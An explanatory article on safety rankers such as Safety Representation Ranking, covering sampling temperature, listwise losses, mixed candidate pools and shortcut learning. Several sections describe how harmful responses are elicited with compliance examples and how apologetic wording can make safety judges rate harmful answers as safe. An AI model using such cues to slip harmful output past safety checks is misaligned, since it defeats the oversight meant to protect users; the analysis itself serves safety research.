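# Why safety methods that rank a model's own responses depend on varied candidates

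## How a safety ranker works and where candidate variety enters

A safety ranker is a trained model that scores several responses to the same prompt to rank the safer ones first. A language model, the generator, produces a set of responses to each prompt (the candidate pool). The ranker scores every response in the pool, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Much of a ranker's appeal is that developers can add it to a finished generator without retraining the generator. The approach can work because a generator that gives a harmful answer on one try will sometimes give a harmless one on the next.

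The ranker can only rank the candidates it is given, so it depends on them differing in safety. Those differences start with how language models produce text.

### Why the same prompt gives different responses

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

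$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate temperature with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words, whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

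| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates probability on the most likely word, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across words. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and most systems sample instead.

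The random draw is a lookup, explained step by step in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. The starting seed determines these numbers, so reusing a seed reproduces the same text if nothing else changes, while a new seed gives new numbers. Because each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next step, one different draw early on can change the rest of the response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

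For safety, the most important draws decide between refusing and complying. In a simplified example, a model facing a harmful prompt has only two possible first words, "Sorry" with a logit of 3 and "Sure" with a logit of 0. At temperature 1, the formula gives "Sure" a probability of 4.7%. This falls to about 0.25% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 12% at 1.5, so temperature can change how often a pool contains any harmful response. But if the gap between the two logits were 15 instead of 3, "Sure" would still come up only about once in 22,000 draws at temperature 1.5.

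### Best-of-N, rankers and filters

Best-of-N is the standard way to make use of this variation. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the generator receives a prompt $x$, samples $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and the system returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Here $r$ is usually a reward model, trained on preferences between responses to give each response a score. The generator needs no further training, and the procedure works with almost any model. With $N = 1$ it is ordinary sampling. A safety ranker replaces $r$ and scores responses for safety instead of general quality.

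A safety ranker differs from a safety filter, which judges each response alone against a fixed standard and either accepts or rejects it. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, can serve as a filter. If all ten candidates for a prompt are harmful, a filter that works correctly rejects them all, and the system can fall back on a stock refusal. A pure ranker still returns the highest-scoring candidate, because it only puts the candidates in order and has no minimum score. A ranker also needs at least two candidates to make a choice, whereas a filter can work on a single response.

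### Safety Representation Ranking

Safety Representation Ranking (SRR) is a safety ranker that Du, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*. It is distinctive because it ranks candidates using the generator's hidden states instead of the candidates' text. Hidden states are the vectors of numbers that a language model computes at each layer while it processes a passage. In Mistral 7B, one of the generators in the SRR experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries.

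The training data consists of prompts, each with several responses labeled safe or unsafe. The main experiments used prepared responses rather than ones the protected model produced in use. SRR takes hidden states for the prompt and each candidate from one of the generator's intermediate layers and passes them together through a single-layer transformer with under 5 million parameters. Training updates only this transformer, and the generator stays frozen.

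There appears to be no revised version of the SRR paper: the 2025 listings at the machine-learning conference ICML repeat its abstract almost word for word. The nearest thing to a successor is a method for mathematics, coding and function calling, which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) present in *Language Ranker*. The two papers share three authors and the same basic design, and the later one sets the design out in convenient notation. Let $i$ be the hidden state for the prompt (the instruction) and $r_1, \dots, r_K$ the hidden states for the $K$ candidates. A projection shrinks these vectors and the transformer layer then mixes information between them:

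$$[\tilde{i}, \tilde{r}_1, \dots, \tilde{r}_K] = \mathrm{Trans}(\mathrm{Proj}([i, r_1, \dots, r_K]))$$

The score of candidate $k$ is the cosine similarity between its processed vector and the prompt's, $s_k = \cos(\tilde{i}, \tilde{r}_k)$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A softmax turns the scores into a probability for each candidate:

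$$q_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j)}$$

The labels define the target that these probabilities should match. With $y_k = 1$ for a safe candidate and $y_k = 0$ for an unsafe one, the target is $t_k = y_k / \sum_j y_j$, which spreads all the probability evenly over the safe candidates. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from target to prediction,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \log \frac{t_k}{q_k}$$

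which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the ranker puts less probability on the safe candidates. This is a listwise loss: one computation covers all the candidates for a prompt at once.

A list of three shows how it behaves. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's flat while the neighbour is away. Candidate A is a flat refusal, candidate B suggests phoning the neighbour or the building manager, and candidate C gives instructions for picking the lock. A and B are safe, so the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Say an untrained ranker gives the three candidates scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4:

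| Candidate | Label | Target | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal | safe | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B, lawful suggestion | safe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| C, lock-picking steps | unsafe | 0 | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.3 | 0.14 |

The loss before training is $0.5\log(0.5/0.40) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.27)$, or about 0.42. A has the top score, so a system using this ranker would return a safe response, but the loss is still well above zero because C outscores B. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is −0.10 for A, −0.23 for B and +0.33 for C. A training step therefore lowers C's score, raises B's quite a lot and raises A's a little. With the scores in the "after" column, the loss is about 0.15.

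This loss treats all safe candidates as equally good, so it does not favour the helpful suggestion in B over the bare refusal in A. Because cosine scores must lie between −1 and 1, a plain softmax can never reach the target exactly. Even the best possible scores here, 1, 1 and −1, leave a loss of about 0.07. This does not affect the ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Zhang and colleagues also tested several of the design choices, though on mathematics and code rather than safety. An intermediate layer did turn out to be the best source of hidden states. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, a listwise ranker scored 46.3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when it used a layer about 60% of the way up the model, compared with 44.9% for the final layer and 41.2% for a layer near the bottom. They attribute this to the last layers specialising in predicting the next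 token, while the middle ones represent the preceding text more fully. Replacing the prompt's hidden state with a generic learned vector lowered the score by about two points.

Comparing the candidates inside the network made little difference to performance. A pointwise version, which scores each candidate without access to the others, came within about half a point of the listwise version on MATH and did slightly better on a coding benchmark. The pointwise version is still a ranker rather than a filter, because the system picks the highest-scoring candidate in the pool. Any method that chooses the best of several candidates therefore depends on their variety, whether or not its architecture is listwise.

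In live use, SRR raised the average rate of safe responses on three benchmarks by roughly 5 to 14 percentage points. Du and colleagues list as a minor limitation that its effectiveness "partly relies on the LLM generating diverse candidate responses", and that a lack of diversity may "somewhat" affect performance. The paper reports no experiment that varies the diversity of the candidate pool and measures the effect on the ranker. It also doesn't specify which kind of diversity is meant, which makes a large difference.

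### Three kinds of diversity

For the question about the neighbour's flat, the generator might produce ten refusals, no two of which share a sentence. One opens with "I can't help with that" and another with "Sorry, but entering someone's home without permission is illegal". This pool has lexical diversity, meaning variation in words and phrases, but no verdict diversity, meaning variation in whether the candidates are safe. All ten are safe, and the user gets a refusal whichever one the ranker picks.

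Semantic diversity is variation in what the candidates mean, whatever their wording. A pool with a refusal, a suggestion to phone the neighbour, a summary of the law on trespass and a question about whether there is an emergency is semantically diverse, but it has no verdict diversity because every response is safe. Conversely, two long explanations of how locks work might match word for word until the last line, where one names the tool to use on this particular door. A measure based on shared words would score them as near-duplicates, even though a safety ranker should judge one safe and the other unsafe.

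Measurements on real models show that responses to the same prompt often differ in wording but get the same safety verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested several models on 876 harmful prompts, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and used another language model to label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, the five responses at temperature 0 were identical for only 17.6% of prompts. Greedy decoding should in principle give the same text every time, and the variation probably came from small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. The five responses got differing labels for just 9.2% of prompts, and in at least a ninth of those cases the labelling model had given identical text different labels. At temperature 1, the labels differed for 22.8% of prompts. Some of these differences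 were between refusal and partial compliance, so the share of prompts whose responses crossed a strict line between safe and unsafe could be lower still.

Which differences between candidates matter also depends on what the ranker scores. Du and colleagues sampled ten answers per MATH problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and let rankers trained only on safety data choose among them. Accuracy was between 68.5% and 69.1%, against 68.7% for the model's default answers. They reasonably present this as evidence that SRR does not damage ordinary performance. On the same model and benchmark, however, a ranker that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise correct solutions raised accuracy from 68.7% to 74.8%, also choosing among ten answers. The candidates probably differed in correctness but hardly at all in safety, so a safety ranker's choice was about as good as a random draw.

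A candidate pool is therefore useful to a safety ranker when it is mixed, with at least one safe and one unsafe response. Lexical and semantic diversity can make a mixed pool more likely, but neither guarantees one.

### Training and selection

Variety matters at two points. During training, the ranker learns to tell safe responses from unsafe ones by comparing those in the pool. Zhang and colleagues train a listwise ranker this way, though for correctness rather than safety. They sample 100 responses per problem at a temperature of 1.5, chosen explicitly for diversity. They then draw random groups of ten and keep only mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses.

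During selection, when the system is answering a real user, the ranker chooses from the pool of candidate responses. It can affect whether the user gets a safe response only if the pool contains both safe and unsafe ones. If all ten responses in a pool are safe, the lack of variety does no harm, because the user gets a safe response regardless of the ranking. If all ten are unsafe, the user gets an unsafe response however they are ranked.

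The limitation in the SRR paper could refer to the training pools or the live pool, and either can lack variety when the other has it. A ranker trained on thousands of well-mixed pools may still be given ten harmful answers to a new attack. A ranker that never saw harmful and harmless answers side by side in training will get little use from a live pool with nine harmful answers and one harmless one.

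## What a ranker can learn from candidates that resemble each other

A listwise ranker learns from differences between candidates for the same prompt. If the candidates all have the same safety label or nearly the same text, the ranker has little to learn from, and the training loss shows how little.

### What one list contributes

In *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, Du and colleagues divide each score by a temperature $\tau$ before applying the softmax. This temperature affects only the ranker and has nothing to do with how the generator samples. With $m$ candidates, the predicted probabilities become

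$$q_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Because the targets $t_k$ sum to one, the KL loss expands to

$$L = \sum_k t_k \log t_k \;-\; \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k t_k s_k \;+\; \log \sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)$$

The first term does not depend on the scores. Differentiating the other two with respect to one score gives $-t_j/\tau$ and $q_j/\tau$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \frac{q_j - t_j}{\tau}$$

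Training moves each score against its gradient, raising it if the candidate's predicted probability is below the target and lowering it if the probability is above. The gradients over a list always add up to zero, so the ranker can only learn from a list how the candidates should score relative to each other.

In the example of the neighbour's flat, at a low temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, the starting scores of 0.6 for the refusal, 0.2 for the lawful suggestion and 0.4 for the lock-picking steps give probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12, and gradients of +3.7, −4.8 and +1.2. A training step now lowers the score of the refusal, even though it is safe and already ranked first, because the target gives it a probability of only 0.5. The loss rewards equal scores among safe candidates as well as a gap between safe and unsafe ones.

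When every response in a list is safe, each target is $1/m$, so the loss only trains the ranker to score the responses equally. The gradient $(q_j - 1/m)/\tau$ vanishes once all the scores are equal. A ranker that gave every possible response the same score, including harmful ones, would have zero loss on such a list.

If every response in a list is unsafe, the target is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If the software fills in zeros, the loss is zero whatever the scores are, so there is no gradient. If it fills in $1/m$, it treats the list like an all-safe one. Either way, the ranker does not learn from the list to score harmful responses below harmless ones.

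In a list with both safe and unsafe candidates, each unsafe candidate has a target of zero and a gradient of $q_j/\tau$. This gradient is always positive, so training always lowers the unsafe candidates' scores, and it raises the safe candidates' scores by the same total. Du and colleagues therefore require at least one safe and one unsafe response in every training list.

The need for varied candidates comes from the loss, and a different loss can avoid it. The pointwise ranker that Zhang and colleagues tested learns from one response at a time, and its gradient is the predicted probability of a correct response minus the label. If a safety ranker were built the same way, training on ten harmful responses to one prompt would still lower all ten scores. But such a ranker can also reduce its loss by learning which prompts tend to get harmful responses, which doesn't help it choose between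 responses to the same prompt. If every training prompt had only safe or only unsafe responses, the ranker could fit all the labels just by recognising the prompt.

### How often sampling gives a mixed list

Suppose each response to a prompt is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $m$ candidates are then safe with probability $p^m$ and all unsafe with probability $(1-p)^m$, which leaves

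$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^m - (1-p)^m$$

| Safe rate $p$ | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a safe rate of 1% produces mixed lists just as rarely as one with a safe rate of 99%.

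I think longer lists help less than the table suggests. If a new ranker gives every candidate the same score, the total upward push on the safe candidates is the unsafe share of the list divided by $\tau$. This is $0.5/\tau$ for a mixed list of two, but only $0.1/\tau$ for a list of ten with one unsafe response. At $p = 0.95$, the average push per list, counting unmixed lists as zero, is about $0.05/\tau$ for either length.

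A developer who draws 2,000 responses from this generator gets about 100 unsafe ones, however long the lists are. But longer lists let the developer compare each unsafe response with more safe ones, which helps average out the quirks of any single safe response.

The same limit applies when Zhang and colleagues draw their groups of ten from 100 responses. At a safe rate of 99%, 100 responses contain one unsafe response on average. If there is exactly one, a tenth of the random groups will include it. A developer can keep drawing until there are plenty of mixed groups, but they will all contain the same unsafe response.

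Safe rates also differ between prompts, which makes mixed lists rarer than the average rate suggests. If a generator answers 95% of prompts safely every time and the other 5% unsafely every time, its average safe rate is 0.95, but it never produces a mixed list.

### Measurements from reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured the effect at scale in reinforcement learning, where a popular training method has the same weakness. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a generator answers each prompt several times and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, using the standardised reward

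$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, and implementations set $A_i$ to zero for every answer. The group's rewards then have no effect on the generator.

Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the exact size of the update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For a group with $k$ right answers out of $G$, it is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average gradient directions of the right and wrong answers. The multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. With the listwise loss, by contrast, the initial push on a safety ranker keeps growing as the share of unsafe candidates rises, and drops to zero only when no safe candidate is left.

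The chance of a unanimous group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is one minus the chance of a mixed list. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a success rate based on 64 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B. With groups of 8, 44% would be unanimous, and with groups of 64, 17% still would be. Drawing groups of 8 from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits real samples well. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same result. Bay and Yearick count these as unanimous at any group size, although a problem with no successes in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of, say, 0.5%.

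Safety verdicts may be even more uniform. In Larsen's tests of Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 1, all five responses got the same label for about 77% of harmful prompts. Bay and Yearick found full agreement in 59% of groups of four answers, although smaller groups should agree more often. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

Training runs with more unanimous groups also tend to have worse results. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), He, Sun and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with groups of 8 responses and found that 28–45% of groups gave no gradient. Across 245 training configurations, the share of such groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the 62% suggests, because the configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy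 in other ways.

Their comparison of remedies on a single 7B model is more direct. Ordinary GRPO scored 65.0% on MATH. Dropping unanimous groups gave 67.1%, and replacing them with fresh samples gave 68.3% but took 1.8 times as much sampling. With three runs per method and a spread of about 1.5 points, these gains are suggestive at best. A third remedy scored 74.1%. It adds artificial rewards to the group's statistics, so that training makes every answer in an all-wrong group less likely. A pointwise loss does something similar for a ranker, since it can lower every score in an all-unsafe list.

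Finer labels can also recover some of the lost information. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes training robot-control models with an added quality score, so that attempts with the same outcome can still earn different rewards. The advantage over plain success-or-failure rewards was largest with groups of 8 attempts and almost disappeared with groups of 32, which are less likely to contain only successes or only failures. By analogy, a safety ranker might learn something from ten harmful responses if the labels recorded how harmful each one was.

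This problem is harder to overcome for rankers than in reinforcement learning, where the generator keeps changing and may later produce both correct and incorrect responses to a question it now always gets wrong. SRR freezes the generator, so if ordinary sampling never yields a safe response to a prompt, training the ranker longer won't change that.

### Which prompts drop out

Discarding unmixed lists therefore changes which prompts the ranker sees. Take 1,000 prompts, with one list of ten responses for each:

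| Safe rate | Prompts | Expected mixed lists | Share of training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 | 86 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 48% |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The borderline prompts are 8% of the total but supply almost half of the training lists. The 20 prompts that always get a harmful response supply none, even though they would account for 29% of the harmful responses if the generator answered each prompt once.

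The omission does no harm for those 20 prompts as long as the live pool comes from the same generator with the same settings, because the pool will contain no safe response to find. It does harm for similar prompts that occasionally get a safe response. Suppose the generator always complies with one style of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) when the topic is burglary, but refuses one time in ten when the topic is fraud. A good ranker could be very useful for the fraud prompts, but if the training data had few of them, the ranker may have seen hardly any harmful responses of the kind this jailbreak produces.

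Du and colleagues keep such prompts in their data by eliciting both safe and harmful responses. The drawback is that the two kinds of response are produced in systematically different ways.

### Candidates that are nearly the same

A list can have both labels and still contain little information, if its candidates are very similar. The case of two candidates is the easiest to analyse, and it is also the one Du and colleagues used in their main experiments. With one safe and one unsafe response, the listwise loss reduces to

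$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{safe}} - s_{\text{unsafe}}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the loss for the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a function of the difference in their scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes training with this loss as logistic regression on reward differences.

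Consider a simple ranker that scores a response as a weighted sum of its features, $s = w \cdot \phi$. Write $d = \phi_{\text{safe}} - \phi_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the difference between the two responses' features, and set $\tau = 1$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_w L = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)\bigr)\, d$$

Each training step moves the weights along $d$. If the two responses have the same value for a feature, that entry of $d$ is zero and the feature's weight does not change. If this is true of every training pair, the data cannot determine the weight. Zhao proves a special case of this, in which adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether the responses to that prompt are good or bad overall.

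If every response in the training data is polite, the weight on politeness keeps its random starting value. If that value is large and positive, the ranker could score a courteous set of lock-picking instructions above a curt refusal in live use. Du and colleagues use a low setting of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and would gradually remove this bias. The ranker would then ignore politeness without having learned whether it matters.

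Real rankers do not have one weight per feature, and what they learn about one feature can carry over to others. The basic result still holds, because the gradient for a pair depends on the difference between the two responses' effects on the weights, which is zero if their hidden states are identical.

Similar candidates can also help a ranker learn. If two explanations of how locks work are identical except that one ends by naming the right tool for picking a lock, the difference shows what makes that one unsafe. Such pairs could be excellent training data if their labels were reliable, but they are also the hardest to label, and Zhao warns that labels for pairs that are too similar may be noisy and expensive.

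The Bradley–Terry model can put numbers on this. Suppose there is a single feature with a true weight of 1. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an estimate, is then $d^2\,\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))$ for a pair that differs by $d$:

| Difference $d$ | Chance that the label favours the better response | Information | Pairs needed to match one pair at $d = 2$ |
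|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 | 42 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 4.7 |

Labels for very close pairs are almost random. Labels for very different pairs are also less informative, because the result is nearly certain in advance. Labels are most informative when the difference is about 2.4.

Keeping only mixed lists makes label errors more damaging. Suppose a generator is safe 99% of the time and a labeller is wrong 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 responses, the labeller correctly marks 99 of the 100 harmful ones as unsafe, but it also marks 99 of the 9,900 safe ones as unsafe, so half of the responses it marks unsafe are actually safe. One such error in a list of ten near-identical refusals makes the list look mixed. Training then lowers the score of one refusal and raises the scores of nine others that are almost the same.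 Larsen's labelling model made errors of this kind.

Near-duplicates also make a dataset look larger than it is. If $m$ quantities have the same variance $v$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $v\,(1 + (m-1)\rho)/m$. An average of $n$ independent quantities has variance $v/n$, and setting the two equal gives the effective sample size

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

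With 20 responses and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1.9. Sampling more responses barely helps, because the effective size cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here. For each benchmark, Du and colleagues took 50 training prompts and made 20 attempts per prompt to elicit a harmful response. If all the attempts succeeded and the correlation were 0.5, the resulting 1,000 harmful responses would be equivalent to about 95 independent ones. The formula is exact only for averages, so it is a rough guide to what a ranker learns, but it suggests that new prompts help more than further responses to old ones. Removing exact duplicates, as Du and colleagues do, does little to solve this problem.

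### Evidence from preference training

Two studies of preference data have tested how different the responses in a training pair should be. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, then measured each model's win rate, corrected for response length, on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.

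Llama 3 8B Instruct had a win rate of 23.75% before this training. Pairs two standard deviations above and two below the mean raised it to 48.18%, whereas pairs at two and one standard deviations above the mean raised it only to 34.63%. A further experiment with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern in more detail. Here the better response is always the highest-scoring one:

| Worse response in the pair | Win rate after training |
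|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 28.42% |
| 1 above | 42.32% |
| At the mean | 48.21% |
| 1 below | 48.27% |
| 2 below | 49.09% |
| Lowest-scoring | 42.01% |

The training loss for the closest pairs hardly fell, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in telling the two responses apart. Pairs of the best and worst responses had the lowest training loss but a mediocre win rate, which suggests the model overfit to outliers. Their win rate fell from 45.23% with 5 samples to 42.01% with 400. Training on the closest pairs still improved the model, so similar responses provide some information, though not much.

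He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also found that moderate score gaps between paired responses work best. They collected responses from 17 open models, had a language model score them from 0 to 9, and trained an 8B model on pairs with different gaps. Training on gaps of 2 or 3 gave an average result across several benchmarks that was 1.29 points higher than training on gaps of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on gaps of 4 or more.

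Very close pairs harmed performance most in the first study, while very wide pairs did in the second. The studies' scales are not comparable, and a gap of one point out of nine may be a clearer difference than one standard deviation among a single model's responses. With 17 models, a wide gap may also pair a competent response with an obviously bad one, which leaves little to learn from the comparison.

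*AIR* also reports that prompts whose responses varied little in score made better training data than prompts whose responses varied a lot, by 4.6 points on one benchmark. This result favours small differences in quality over large ones. It does not show that a model can learn from responses of equal quality, because the low-variance prompts still supplied pairs with a better and a worse response.

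Both studies trained generators, so applying their findings to safety rankers is an inference. It is strongest for pairs that are very close, because DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as the rankers, and in both cases the gradient shrinks as two responses become alike. The inference is weaker for pairs that are very far apart, because a generator has to learn to write the better response while a ranker only has to recognise it, so overfitting to outliers may affect them differently.

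If the inference holds for wide pairs, it matters for SRR, because most of its training pairs contrast a refusal with open compliance. A ranker trained on such pairs may not learn to distinguish between more similar responses, such as a general explanation of locks and one that names the tool for a particular door. To test this directly, researchers could train separate copies of the same ranker on equal numbers of close, moderate or wide pairs, with carefully checked labels, and compare their results on new pools of each kind.

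## How the source of the candidates shapes what the ranker learns

A ranker needs training pools with both safe and unsafe responses, but ordinary sampling often fails to produce both. Developers can produce the missing responses by steering the generator, raising its temperature, or taking responses from other models. Each method leaves traces in the text. If a trace correlates with the safety label, the ranker can learn to detect the trace instead of judging safety.

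### How SRR made its pairs

In the SRR experiments, reported in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, Du and colleagues steered the model by placing example exchanges before each harmful prompt. For 20 attempts the examples showed a model complying with harmful requests, and for another 20 they showed a model refusing. Language models tend to imitate such examples, so the first set yields mostly harmful responses and the second mostly refusals.

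A keyword filter then removed responses that had not turned out as intended, checking the safe ones for "sorry", "unable", "illegal" and "understand", and the harmful ones for "sure" and "certainly". Each training group contained one safe response and one harmful response.

As a result, the label depends on which examples came before the prompt. Anything that differs between the two sets of responses predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with safety. A surface feature that predicts the label is called a shortcut.

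The keywords are the most obvious shortcut, because the filter ties them to the labels. Length could be another, since a refusal is usually shorter than a set of instructions. The filter also narrows what counts as safe. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, the model might suggest phoning the neighbour, but that response has none of the four keywords, so the filter would probably remove it. The remaining safe responses are nearly all refusals, so a ranker could get almost every training pair right by ranking refusals above everything else.

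The ranker may also learn less obvious shortcuts. SRR represents a response by the hidden state of its last token, taken from a layer about a quarter of the way up the generator. At such an early layer, this vector probably reflects the end of the response more than the beginning. Refusals often end with an offer of other help, whereas long instructions may hit a length limit and stop mid-sentence, so the ranker could tell them apart by their endings. Du and colleagues do not test which features their ranker uses.

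Training does not favor the real feature over a shortcut that always accompanies it. In the weighted-sum ranker from the previous section, the weights move along $d$, the difference between the safe and the unsafe response. Suppose the ranker has two features, harmless content and an apology, and the hidden states encode the apology twice as strongly. If every safe response has both features and every unsafe one has neither, then $d = (1, 2)$ for every pair. Weights that start at zero stay proportional to $(1, 2)$ however long training lasts, and the ranker gets every training pair right.

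In live use, the same ranker might choose between a lawful suggestion with no apology, (1, 0), and lock-picking steps that open with "Sorry to hear you're locked out", (0, 2). It would score the suggestion 1 and the lock-picking steps 4, up to a common factor.

Language models acting as safety judges do make this kind of mistake. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant modified responses to include features common in safe ones, such as an apology, a citation or an offer to help with something else. According to the summary in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), apologetic language could flip the judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. These judges were general-purpose models rather than rankers trained on steered pairs, so the result shows how strongly the cue can sway a judge but doesn't establish that SRR relies on it.

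### What SRR's accuracy can show

Du and colleagues tested their rankers on new prompts, with pairs made the same way. The table gives the average accuracy over three generators; guessing would score 50%. The figures come from the paper's tables because its text attributes several of them to the wrong model.

| Trained on | Tested on HarmBench | Tested on SorryBench | Tested on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
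| HarmBench | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| SorryBench | 82.2% | 87.9% | 81.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.4% | 79.4% | 90.3% |

All three benchmarks are collections of harmful requests. Accuracy is 88–90% when the training and test prompts come from the same collection and 77–86% when they don't. The baseline, a reward model built on the small 2019 model GPT-2, averaged 45–62%, so beating it was not hard. Some test sets were also small. The JailbreakBench percentages are consistent with test sets of around 45 pairs or fewer, where one pair changes the result by at least two points.

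These results show that the hidden states contain information the ranker can use to separate the two kinds of response, even on prompts it wasn't trained on. They can't show whether that information is about safety, because a rule that only looked for the filter's keywords should also do very well on these pairs, perhaps better than the ranker did. Testing on another collection doesn't help much, because the same steering and filter produced those pairs, so they contain the same shortcuts. The drop in accuracy between collections does suggest that the ranker is not a pure keyword detector, since a keyword rule should work about equally well on every collection.

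Du and colleagues also tested two other kinds of harm. Accuracy averaged 94.3% on prompts about privacy infringement but only 52.5% on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social bias. Responses to BBQ probably differ in what they assume about people rather than in whether they refuse. The low accuracy could therefore mean that the ranker had mostly learned to recognise refusals, or that its input layer carried too little information about bias.

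A better test would break the link between wording and label. Researchers could write refusals that open with "Sure, let me explain why I won't do that" and harmful answers that open with an apology, and see which the ranker scores higher.

### Pairs from ordinary sampling

Steering is unnecessary if the generator is unsafe often enough. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails*, a large safety dataset, from the responses of a single model, Alpaca 7B, which has little safety training. They set the temperature to 1.5 and chose each token from the 30 most likely. In the smaller of their two releases, three-quarters of the prompts have three different responses, and human annotators marked 43% of all responses as safe.

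One model produced every response in this dataset under the same settings, so the ranker cannot predict the label from the source or the settings. It could still use the style of a refusal to predict the label, but most of the safe responses are not stock refusals.

The high temperature garbled some of the text. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), a Peking University team that included some of the BeaverTails researchers, tried to avoid this in a later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They used three Alpaca models of different generations, sampling one response per prompt at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature. They then removed the garbled responses and kept good ones that had little text in common. They report 32% less garbled or unclear content than in BeaverTails.

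This selection favors candidates that differ in wording, whether or not they differ in verdict. If one of the three models gives unsafe responses more often than the others, the ranker could also learn to use the source of a response as a cue to its safety.

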